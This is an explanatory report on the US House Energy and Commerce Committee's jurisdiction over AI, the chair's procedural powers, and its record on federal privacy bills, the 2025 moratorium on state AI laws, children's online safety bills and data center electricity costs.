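# The House Energy and Commerce Committee's authority, leadership and record on AI

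## The committee's authority over AI and the chair's powers

The Committee on Energy and Commerce is a standing committee of the US House of Representatives. It writes legislation on interstate commerce, consumer protection, telecommunications, health and energy, so most bills that would regulate AI companies come to it. The House created it on December 14, 1795, as the Committee on Commerce and Manufactures. In the 2025–2026 Congress it has six subcommittees and 54 members, 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired it from January 2019 to January 2023. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, then chaired it until January 2025, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired it since. Pallone is now the ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on the committee. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so the chair passes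 to their party on January 3, 2027, and Pallone is the likely successor.

### How AI bills fall under House Rule X

A House committee may consider and report bills only on the subjects in its jurisdiction, which the House assigns in clause 1 of House Rule X. Paragraph (f) of that clause covers Energy and Commerce, and the *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) reprint it in full. None of its fifteen entries is artificial intelligence, so whether an AI bill goes to the committee depends on what the bill would regulate.

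The broadest entry is "Interstate and foreign commerce generally." A company that offers a chatbot across the country is engaged in interstate commerce, so this entry covers a bill setting national duties for AI developers. It also covers bills on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, such as the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws that the committee put forward in 2025. Consumer protection, a separate entry, covers bills that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce, and it includes more than its wording suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, gives the example of vehicle safety, which the House treats as consumer protection even though another committee handles roads. Bills on self-driving cars go to Energy and Commerce on that basis.

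The table matches the main kinds of AI bill to entries in the rule. The agencies and subcommittees it lists are based on the January 2025 resolution in which the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) divided up its work.

| Kind of AI bill | Entry in Rule X, clause 1(f) | Main agencies | Subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules for AI developers; preemption of state AI laws | Interstate and foreign commerce | FTC, Department of Commerce | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade |
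| Privacy, chatbots, self-driving cars | Consumer affairs and consumer protection | FTC, Consumer Product Safety Commission, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade |
| AI-generated phone calls, liability of online platforms | Interstate and foreign communications | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Communications and Technology |
| AI in medical devices and drug development | Health; biomedical research | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Department of Health and Human Services | Health |
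| Electricity for data centers | National energy policy; generation, transmission and pricing of power | Department of Energy, Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Energy |
| Water for data centers | None by name | Environmental Protection Agency | Environment |

The committee legislates on drinking water and air pollution, the subjects in the last row, though the paragraph mentions neither. The entry for public health covers some of this work, and precedent can cover the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service, once the House has sent a bill to a committee, it sends similar bills there too, even if the first assignment was a mistake that nobody corrected. The House also presumes that later amendments to a law belong to the committee that originated it. For AI, this presumption may come to matter more than the list of subjects, because whichever committee originates a broad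 AI statute will start with a claim to every revision of it.

The list of subjects under the committee's authority also changes. According to the annotated *Rules of the House of Representatives*, the committee gained specific authority over consumer protection, health and biomedical research only in 1975, and over most of the energy subjects on the list in 1981.

### The subcommittees and their AI work

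The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, led by Gus Bilirakis of Florida, gets privacy bills and most consumer AI bills, mainly because it oversees the FTC. The United States has no separate privacy regulator for business, and the FTC polices companies' handling of personal data as part of consumer protection. This arrangement predates the current interest in AI. A 2009 list of subcommittees from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Republicans already had "privacy matters generally" under consumer protection, beside the FTC. The 2016 description of *Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* kept it there and added data security. Bills on chatbots sold to the public go to the same subcommittee because they also concern what a company may do to its customers.

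On paper, the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology has a rival claim to AI, because its jurisdiction includes "technology generally," the liability protection of internet services, and the privacy of communications. House rules do not divide jurisdiction between the two subcommittees. Under the committee's Rule 8, the majority party's members on the committee set the subcommittees' jurisdictions at the start of each Congress, so Democrats could change them in January 2027 if they win the House majority.

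For now, Bilirakis is largely responsible for the committee's AI agenda. The *Authorization and Oversight Plan of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* for 2025–2026 discusses AI only in the part on his subcommittee's subjects, under privacy, manufacturing and the Commerce Department, and treats it mostly as an industry to promote. The privacy passage commits the committee to stronger consumer protection "without stifling beneficial innovations," with AI as the first example. According to the committee, his subcommittee met on twelve bills in 2026 and approved by voice vote a bill on American competitiveness in memory chips, which AI data centers buy in bulk.

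On December 17, 2025, the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, chaired by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, held a hearing on AI and biology. Joyce, a physician, welcomed faster drug discovery but said the government had to keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate. One witness, Dr. Pannu, told members that Congress could make gene synthesis screening mandatory, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Such a law would require companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences. President Trump had called for legislation on screening in an executive order that May. But the subcommittee's remit covers only oversight of agencies and investigations, so a screening bill would have to go to another subcommittee, probably Health.

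On September 3, 2026, Gary Palmer of Alabama chaired an Environment subcommittee hearing on two draft bills. One would renew federal drinking water programs, and the other, the Water Cost Accountability Act, is meant to keep the cost of serving data centers off other customers' water bills. In his opening statement, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee published, Palmer welcomed a $15 billion data center investment in his district. He also argued that families and small businesses there should not pay for infrastructure that such facilities make necessary.

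Legislative jurisdiction is the power to receive bills and report them to the House. Oversight means reviewing how existing laws and agencies work, which Rule X instructs every standing committee to do continuously. Oversight can extend to companies as well as agencies. A committee may subpoena witnesses and documents and may delegate that power to its chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Affecting Committees* (2005). A chair can therefore press an AI company for its records even when no bill is pending, but changing what the company must do takes a law.

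Energy and Commerce is an authorizing committee, which means it creates programs, sets their rules and may authorize sums for them. The Appropriations Committee decides how much money an agency gets each year. If Energy and Commerce gave the FTC the job of policing AI products and authorized a hundred new investigators, the FTC could hire them only if Appropriations provided the money. Funding for the drinking water programs in the draft renewal also depends on Appropriations.

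### From introduction to the House floor

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. In practice, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan officer, chooses them in the Speaker's name. Under Rule XII, each committee with jurisdiction over a provision should get a chance to consider it. A sponsor can therefore influence the referral through the bill's wording. Enforcement by the FTC favors referral to Energy and Commerce, while a criminal penalty would give the Judiciary Committee a claim.

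If several committees have a claim to a bill, the Speaker names the one responsible for its main subject as the primary committee and adds the others. All of them receive the whole text, but each may act only on the parts within its jurisdiction. The Speaker rarely gives the primary committee a deadline, so it can hold a bill for an entire two-year Congress. Once it has reported the bill, the Speaker usually sets a date by which the additional committees must finish or lose the bill. The Speaker can also wait until one committee has reported a bill before sending it to another, and always gives the second committee a time limit.

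One of the chair's regular tasks is to protect the committee's jurisdiction when bills are referred (Schneider and Koempel 2018, *House Committee Chairs*). The Parliamentarian hears arguments from interested members on contested wording, so the ranking member may also make a case, but neither the chair nor the ranking member has a vote on the referral.

The committee's Rule 10 calls for a bill to go to a subcommittee within two weeks of its arrival, unless the full committee acts first or votes to keep it. If more than one subcommittee has a claim, the chair decides whether they work at the same time or in sequence. Most bills get no further action, because the majority's leaders and staff on each committee pick a relatively small share to work on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025). A chair who dislikes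 an AI bill can therefore stop it by leaving it off the calendar.

A chosen bill usually gets a hearing, though a committee can act without one. The chair selects the subject, the witnesses and the speaking order. Subcommittee chairs need the full committee chair's approval to set dates, so Bilirakis cannot schedule a hearing on an AI bill if Guthrie objects. The minority's one firm right at a hearing is to call its own witnesses for at least one day, if a majority of its committee members ask before the hearing ends. The ranking member also gets an opening statement, and questioning alternates between the parties.

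The next step is the markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward. It often takes place twice, in the subcommittee and then in the full committee. The chair's strongest tool is the choice of the starting text, because every provision in it survives unless someone persuades a majority to change it. The chair may also replace the introduced bill with a complete substitute. Committee rules require that members receive a substitute at least 24 hours ahead, compared with three days for other texts. A substitute also lets the majority cut off debate and further amendments when it chooses.

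The ranking member can offer amendments, challenge procedure and, with the support of one-fifth of the members present, force a recorded vote. Winning such a vote is harder. Absent members cannot vote, because the House banned proxy voting in committees in 1995. If all 24 Democrats attend and both parties vote as blocs, six Republican absences would produce a tie, which is enough to defeat a motion.

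Committee members can bypass a chair who refuses to schedule a bill. Three members can request a special meeting in writing, and if the chair does not arrange one within the time allowed, a majority of the committee can order it. That majority is 28 of 54, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to defy their own chair. The Congressional Research Service finds that committees have rarely, if ever, used the procedure successfully since the House adopted it in 1970. The risk of a revolt within the chair's own party still limits the chair somewhat.

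Finally, the committee votes to report the bill to the House, with a majority of members present. The chair prepares the written report, and members who disagree get at least two more days to add their views. The chair then consults the party's leaders about a floor date and names the member who will manage the bill in debate. Those leaders control the floor schedule, so a bill the committee has reported may never get a floor vote.

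A bill can move slowly even without a dispute. One example is H.R. 1588, which is unrelated to AI and whose dates come from the bill tracker LegiPlex. On February 26, 2025, the House sent it to Natural Resources as the primary committee and to Energy and Commerce as one of two additional committees. Energy and Commerce's communications subcommittee marked it up almost nine months later, on November 18, and the full committee approved it 50 to 0 on December 3.

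The committee's rules require the chair to involve the ranking member in several decisions, but do not give the ranking member a veto. The chair need only consult the ranking member to cancel a regular meeting or postpone a recorded vote. To shorten the notice for a markup or extend the questioning of a witness, the chair needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, which the majority can expect to win. The ranking member can still delay these decisions and expose them.

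### How broad the jurisdiction is

The House Energy and Commerce Committee claims "the broadest jurisdiction of any congressional authorizing committee." The claim is plausible if breadth means how much of the private economy a committee can regulate. Energy and Commerce has fewer entries in Rule X (fifteen) than Agriculture (twenty) or Armed Services (sixteen), but one of its entries covers interstate commerce generally, while Agriculture's include subjects as narrow as the dairy industry and crop insurance.

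The committee lacks jurisdiction over several areas that matter for AI. It cannot write tax law, so a tax credit for building data centers would belong to Ways and Means. Armed Services handles military AI. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, including whether developers may train models on books and music without permission. Education and Workforce covers wages and working conditions. The House moved securities and stock exchanges to Financial Services in 2001, so much of AI-driven trading is also outside Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction.

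Energy and Commerce lost jurisdiction over the Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of today's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in 1958, when the House gave it to a new science committee. NIST now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, so the Science Committee also has a claim to any bill on testing the most capable models.

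## Privacy bills under Pallone and McMorris Rodgers

Before 2025, the committee came closest to regulating AI through two consumer privacy bills. A general privacy law limits the personal data that companies may collect and use, including in AI systems, and can impose duties on companies that let software make decisions about people. If a company sells software that scores rental applicants, for example, a privacy law could stop it from buying applicants' location histories and require it to check whether the scores put applicants of one race at a disadvantage.

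Such a law leaves out much of AI. The 2022 bill exempted publicly available information, so it would have done little about chatbots trained on public web pages. It also would not have covered dangers that do not depend on personal data, such as a model helping someone make weapons. Even so, one industry witness warned that the bill could harm "innovation in artificial intelligence," according to SC Magazine's *National data privacy law draws mixed reaction from civil liberties, industry groups*.

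### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022

In Pallone's four years as chair, the committee's work on AI itself was modest. The American COMPETE Act, which became law in December 2020, required the Commerce Department and the FTC to study AI and other new technologies. Pallone's Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021, which did not become law, would have removed platforms' liability protection when they knowingly or recklessly made personalized recommendations that contributed to serious injury. His most ambitious technology bill was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which he negotiated with McMorris Rodgers, then the ranking member, and Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

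Earlier privacy bills had stalled over whether to preempt, or override, state laws and whether to let individuals sue companies that break the law, known as a private right of action. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) describes an earlier proposal from each party. A 2021 draft by the committee's Republicans would have preempted state privacy laws and allowed no private suits. A bill by Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce, would have allowed suits and preempted only state laws weaker than the federal one. In the 2022 compromise, Republicans accepted private suits and Democrats accepted preemption, both with limits.

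The bill's central rule, data minimization, allowed a company to collect and use personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the service a customer had requested, or for one of seventeen listed purposes. For example, a flashlight app could not record its users' movements just because its privacy policy mentioned the practice.

The bill also barred most companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex or another protected trait. The largest companies had to assess their algorithms, describe what they were doing to reduce possible harms, and send the results to the FTC. This duty applied to algorithms that posed a "consequential risk of harm," according to *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank that considers such assessments too costly. The assessments mainly informed the FTC, and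 any penalty for a biased algorithm would have had to be based on the ban on discrimination.

The bill allowed private suits starting two years after enactment. People could seek damages, court orders and legal fees in federal court, but first had to notify the FTC or their state attorney general. Small and medium-sized businesses got a chance to fix the problem before a suit. The bill preempted state laws covered by its provisions but preserved sixteen categories of them and a few laws it named.

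The committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats, but five other California Democrats voted yes. Guthrie, Bilirakis and Joyce, the Republicans behind the committee's privacy work today, also voted yes. According to Curi's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*, no comprehensive privacy bill had cleared a House committee before.

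Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another California Democrat, never brought the bill to a House vote. California's attorney general and nine colleagues from other states had written to Congress that the bill would prevent states from adopting stronger privacy protections, and that they wanted a federal minimum instead. In September 2022 Pelosi said the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their own state's law. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee that would have handled the bill, objected on different grounds. She said it had "major enforcement holes," and she wanted a broader duty on companies not to use people's data in ways that injure them. With Cantwell opposed, Pelosi had little reason to push California's delegation into a vote. The House committee filed its formal report on December 30, 2022, according to Congress Docket, four days before that Congress ended and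 the bill died.

### The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024

McMorris Rodgers became chair in January 2023 and presented a national privacy law as the first step in governing AI. In April 2024 she and Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. The draft dropped the two-year wait for private suits and let people with serious privacy injuries sue even if they had signed an arbitration clause. These changes partly addressed Cantwell's complaint about enforcement.

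The first draft was at least as strict on algorithms as the 2022 bill. It kept the ban on discriminatory uses of data and the assessments, and it added a right to opt out of a company's use of algorithms for major decisions, such as those on housing, employment, credit or insurance. A subcommittee sent a revised version to the full committee on May 23. On June 20 McMorris Rodgers released another version without the civil rights section or the opt-out for major decisions. ITIF confirms that the last draft added nothing to companies' existing civil rights obligations.

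McMorris Rodgers made the cuts to win Republican support, but she lost support on the left. Civil rights groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, asked the committee to postpone its vote until the protections were back in the bill. House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, still opposed the private right of action, as did Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the full committee's June 27 markup minutes before it was due to start. Her party's leaders had made clear that they would not bring the bill to the floor, so a vote would have exposed the split among Republicans for no gain.

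State interests also counted against the bill. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that it would have displaced strong laws in Illinois and Washington, and that David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, attributes the failure of some past bills partly to lawmakers from California and other states who opposed preemption. But leaders of the chair's own party decided the outcome in both 2022 and 2024.

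McMorris Rodgers had more success with narrower bills aimed at foreign governments. In March 2024 the committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business. She and Pallone also wrote a bill to ban data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Both became law that April. The committee approved child safety and children's privacy bills in September, but the House had not voted on them by the time she retired from Congress in January 2025.

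### Floor, ceiling and exceptions

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 shows what is at stake in preemption. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says that suits under this law made Clearview AI stop selling its facial recognition system to private companies (Fitzgerald (2026), in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn’t it*).

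Suppose Congress requires consent for face scans but leaves enforcement to government agencies, and a store in Chicago scans a customer's face without asking. What the customer can do depends on the kind of preemption:

- **Federal floor.** Congress sets a national minimum and states may be stricter. The Illinois law survives, so the customer can sue the store. In a state with no such law, the federal minimum applies alone.
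- **Federal ceiling.** Congress sets a standard that states may not exceed. The Illinois law falls, and the customer can only complain to the FTC or the state attorney general.
- **Ceiling with exceptions.** The result depends on the list. The 2022 bill preserved the Illinois law by name, so the customer could still sue. The April 2024 draft would have replaced it but let people in Illinois claim the same damages under federal law.

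Supporters of a floor argue that states can respond to new technology faster than Congress can. The ten attorneys general made this argument in 2022, and the Illinois law supports it, since the state acted on face scans in 2008 and Congress still hasn't passed a general law on them. But under a floor, companies would still have to follow many different state laws, and avoiding that is the main thing businesses want from a federal bill.

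The usual argument for a ceiling is that one rule costs less to follow and protects everyone equally. Bilirakis told a June 2026 hearing that 22 states had privacy laws and that Americans' protection depended "entirely on which state they're in," according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). He is right about the gap, but a floor would also close it, because people in the other 28 states would get the federal minimum either way. A ceiling adds uniformity for companies, but people in stricter states would lose some protection if the federal standard fell below their own. A strong standard would reduce that loss, though states could not add to it when technology changed.

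Exceptions make preemption easier to pass, as the 53 to 2 vote suggests, and they preserve state laws that people already rely on. ITIF objects that they "fundamentally undermine the purpose of preemption," since a company must still check which state laws survive. Exceptions also favor states that acted early, because one that names the Illinois law does not cover another state that wants to copy it.

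### The SECURE Data Act and Pallone's response

Guthrie started over in February 2025, a month after he became chair, with a working group of nine Republicans under Joyce. Among its goals, Joyce said, was a bill that "can earn consensus among committee Republicans," a much narrower aim than that of the bipartisan deals of 2022 and 2024. Joyce introduced the resulting bill, H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act, on April 21, 2026. It went to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees, according to the official text of the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

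The table compares the three bills, largely on the basis of ITIF's analysis.

| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill, last draft | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on data collection | What the requested service needs, or a listed purpose | What the requested service needs, or a listed purpose | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
| Algorithms and civil rights | Ban on discriminatory uses; assessments | Nothing beyond existing law | Nothing beyond existing law |
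| State privacy laws | Ceiling with exceptions | Ceiling with exceptions | Ceiling |
| Private suits | Limited | Limited | None |
| Furthest stage | Full committee, 53–2 | Subcommittee, with an earlier draft | Subcommittee hearing |

For AI companies, the weaker limit on data collection may be the most valuable change. A retailer that wanted to train a model on its customers' purchase records could list training as a purpose in its privacy policy and then collect whatever data that purpose needed. Fitzgerald argues that the rule rewards companies for listing as many purposes as possible, in the broadest terms. ITIF replies that most state privacy laws already use this standard and that stricter limits raise costs. The bill would give consumers some control over AI decisions by letting them opt out of profiling for decisions with legal effects. Companies would also need consent to process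 sensitive data.

The bill would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Fitzgerald lists the Illinois biometric law, Colorado's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions among the laws at risk. If she is right, the bill would do part of what the 2025 moratorium on enforcing state AI laws was meant to do. Her list is probably near the upper limit of what the bill would preempt. The Supreme Court reads such wording broadly, but it has said that laws with only a remote effect on the federal subject may survive. In *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect the bill to displace general privacy laws and data broker registries, but only "possibly some sectoral state laws."

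Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill. They would first have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation, according to *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. ITIF supports excluding private suits, which it says would expose companies to baseless claims. Fitzgerald argues that data collection is too vast for government agencies to police alone, and that states where only the attorney general can sue have seen little enforcement. The 2022 bill tried to address both concerns by requiring advance notice to regulators and setting no fixed payment per violation. According to Fitzgerald, the SECURE Data Act would also eliminate the Video Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that lets people sue over the misuse of their viewing records. A committee aide said there had been "some abuses" of that law's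 right to sue, S&P Global reported.

Pallone rejected the SECURE Data Act at the June 3 hearing. He said it would stop Maryland from protecting its residents against the sale of their sensitive data, and would end Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. In his opening statement, published by the committee's Democrats as *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026), he called for a national law that makes companies responsible for how they collect and use data. He had negotiated a national standard that preempted state laws himself, and did not object to the idea of one. California's privacy agency went further and asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026).

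Some Republicans also had doubts. At the same hearing, Kat Cammack of Florida said companies should need people's consent before sharing their data. For all but sensitive data, the bill only lets them opt out. By the end of August the bill had eleven sponsors, all Republicans, but no markup, which Guthrie could have scheduled, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In September, Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2026 was "vanishingly small." A bipartisan agreement on children's online safety had included some privacy and data broker provisions that June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

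The SECURE Data Act will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate that day, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). If Pallone returns as chair and Cantwell takes back Senate Commerce, the two Democrats who could not agree on a privacy bill in 2022 will lead the committees that would write the next one. Their positions are closer now because Cantwell accepted a federal ceiling on state privacy laws, with exceptions, in 2024. They would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Republicans have moved away from the private lawsuits that both Democrats supported.

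## State AI laws, child safety and data centers under Guthrie and Bilirakis

Guthrie's first major action on AI as chair was an attempt to stop states from regulating it. On May 11, 2025, four months after taking over, he released the committee's part of the Republican budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The committee approved its part of the bill three days later, but the Senate voted almost unanimously that summer to remove the moratorium. Guthrie and Bilirakis made more progress with narrower bills on sexual deepfakes, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centers.

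### The ten-year moratorium

The bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years after it became law. The last term included software that materially influences human decisions, such as a program that ranks job applicants. States could still have passed AI laws to enforce after the ten years ended.

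The moratorium's main exception, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *Policy analysis*, let states enforce laws that treated AI the same as other technology with comparable functions. The moratorium also exempted requirements that federal law imposed, laws that removed obstacles to AI, and cost-based fees that applied equally to other systems.

If a landlord in Colorado had used software that rejected tenants because of their race, the state could still have enforced its ordinary ban on housing discrimination, which applies however a landlord makes decisions. It could not have enforced the Colorado AI Act, which puts special duties on high-risk AI systems. Most of the 19 states that then had general privacy laws would have lost the rules on automated decisions in those laws but kept the other provisions.

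The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. This spending helped the moratorium qualify for budget reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision from such a bill if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. Guthrie said the moratorium would "protect the integrity of this project" from state laws, according to the privacy association IAPP. The connection was weak, because the Commerce Department can buy software regardless of state AI laws such as Colorado's rules on tenant screening. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, told Congress that the provision violated the Byrd rule.

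The committee approved the moratorium 29 to 24 early on May 14, after defeating an amendment to remove it. The House passed the budget bill containing it on May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. Bilirakis held his subcommittee's hearing on AI regulation on May 21, a week after the committee vote and a day before the House vote, when witnesses had almost no chance of changing the text.

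In the Senate, Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. This got it past the Byrd rule, but it lacked the support to stay in the budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. The count overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. The bill became law three days later without the moratorium.

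### The arguments for and against a pause

Supporters argued that AI is interstate commerce, that differing state laws burden developers, that a pause would give Congress time to act, and that general laws would protect people in the meantime. Opponents disputed each claim.

Supporters of the moratorium saw regulation as a job for Congress because companies sell the same AI products in every state. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the committee (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). Cruz pointed to a 1998 law that temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. Lawmakers from seven states replied that the moratorium probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Zweifel-Keegan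 also considers the link to interstate commerce weaker for AI than for taxes on online sales.

The constitutional objection would probably have failed. Since 1978 Congress has barred states from enforcing their own laws on airline prices, and the Supreme Court treats that ban as a valid protection for airlines. But having the power to displace state laws does not mean Congress should use it before writing any rules of its own.

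John Joyce raised the burden on developers at the May 21 hearing, saying that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions and requirements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium a year earlier. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions," according to the news site MeriTalk. A large company can pay lawyers to track these definitions, while a startup may have to stay out of some states.

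Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland, told IAPP that many state legislators were already working together to limit such differences. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified that state laws should set a minimum standard and that large AI companies needed more scrutiny. Joyce's figure overstates the problem, because companies must follow only bills that pass. Conflicting laws would still be costly for a small developer, but the moratorium gave the largest companies the same relief. Exempting small companies from the heaviest duties would have helped them while preserving more protection.

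Gross (2025) reports in *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations* that Obernolte argued a pause was necessary because state lawmakers felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and were preventing Congress from agreeing on a federal one. He said he would love the pause to last "months, not years." Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, answered that Republicans should pass national protections before discussing preemption. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law, supported a pause but preferred two to four years.

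Schrier's argument was stronger. The committee had failed to get a privacy law through the House in 2022 and again in 2024, and the moratorium set no deadline for a federal AI law. Suspending state laws for a decade would also have given developers less reason to accept federal rules, and Obernolte's short pause could easily have lasted the full ten years.

Thierer responded to safety concerns by saying that states could still use their laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive practices. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, pointed to California laws against harms that federal law did not clearly protect against. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, cited a 14-year-old from her state who took his own life after forming a close relationship with a chatbot. She accused Republicans of taking "the cops off the beat." Kak added that products exploiting children would not have spread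 so widely if general laws were enough.

Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, partly answered the critics by telling a conference that a state might still sue an AI company for unfair or deceptive conduct, as long as the state did not rely on its AI statute. Such a suit could compensate people after an injury but would do less to prevent one, because a general consumer law does not require a chatbot company to give a suicidal teenager a crisis line number.

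In November 2025, President Trump and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the push to preempt state AI laws by trying to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but opposition in both parties kept it out. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and putting some states' broadband money at risk. Because an executive order cannot override state law by itself, the order also called for a legislative proposal exempting state child safety laws from preemption.

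### Deepfakes, chatbots and children's safety

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces this requirement. The committee had approved the bill 49 to 1 in April, and the House had passed it 409 to 2. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote the Senate bill that became law, so Guthrie's main contribution was to move it quickly. The act has no clause overriding state laws, so it avoided the dispute that defeated the moratorium.

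Bilirakis's main project has been the Kids Online Safety Act. He and Castor sponsored a House version together in 2024, but she opposed the one he introduced in December 2025. The 2025 bill left out the Senate version's "duty of care," a general obligation on platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. It would also have displaced state laws that relate to its provisions, broad wording that the SECURE Data Act also uses. A state could therefore have lost a stricter rule on addictive design without getting an equivalent federal rule.

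In early 2026 the full committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 28 to 24. It approved two related bills at the same meeting, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages and get parents' consent for minors, passed 26 to 23. Sammy's Law, which would let parents connect safety software to their children's social media accounts, passed 36 to 16. By contrast, five energy bills drew no opposing votes that day.

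Members also discussed the SAFE BOTs Act, a chatbot bill by Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. It had no separate vote, and neither did Bilirakis's bill, which suggests that the KIDS Act carried both. As Houchin described it, her bill would:

- bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals;
- require companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI;
- require a crisis hotline number when a minor raises suicide or self-harm;
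- require prompts to take a break after long conversations;
- order a federal study of chatbots' long-term effects on minors' mental health.

The hotline rule directly addresses cases like the one Castor described. The disclosure rule may help less, because a teenager can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is software. None of the duties Houchin listed would stop a company from designing a chatbot to encourage that attachment.

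The party-line vote was a poor start for a bill that would need Democratic votes in the Senate, but the bipartisan agreement on children's online safety followed in June. These bills, like the SECURE Data Act, will expire if they are not enacted by January 3.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Guthrie won his broadest bipartisan support on data centers. In a University of Massachusetts survey in late August 2026, 65 percent of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans. One reason is fear of higher electricity bills. A large data center can require new power plants and transmission lines, and a utility may recover the cost from all its customers. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026*, Castor (2026) said average bills had already risen more than 18 percent in a year and a half, though data centers were not necessarily responsible.

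The White House had obtained a voluntary pledge from technology companies and utilities to keep these costs off other customers' bills. In June Guthrie said he wanted to put the pledge "into statute," according to Quiñones (2026) in *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*. The following week, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Castor introduced H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act.

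The bill would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which requires state utility regulators to consider certain federal standards. The standard would apply to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. Their rates or contracts would have to cover the full additional cost of any power plants, transmission lines or local equipment needed to serve them. The data centers would also have to provide financial guarantees for those costs.

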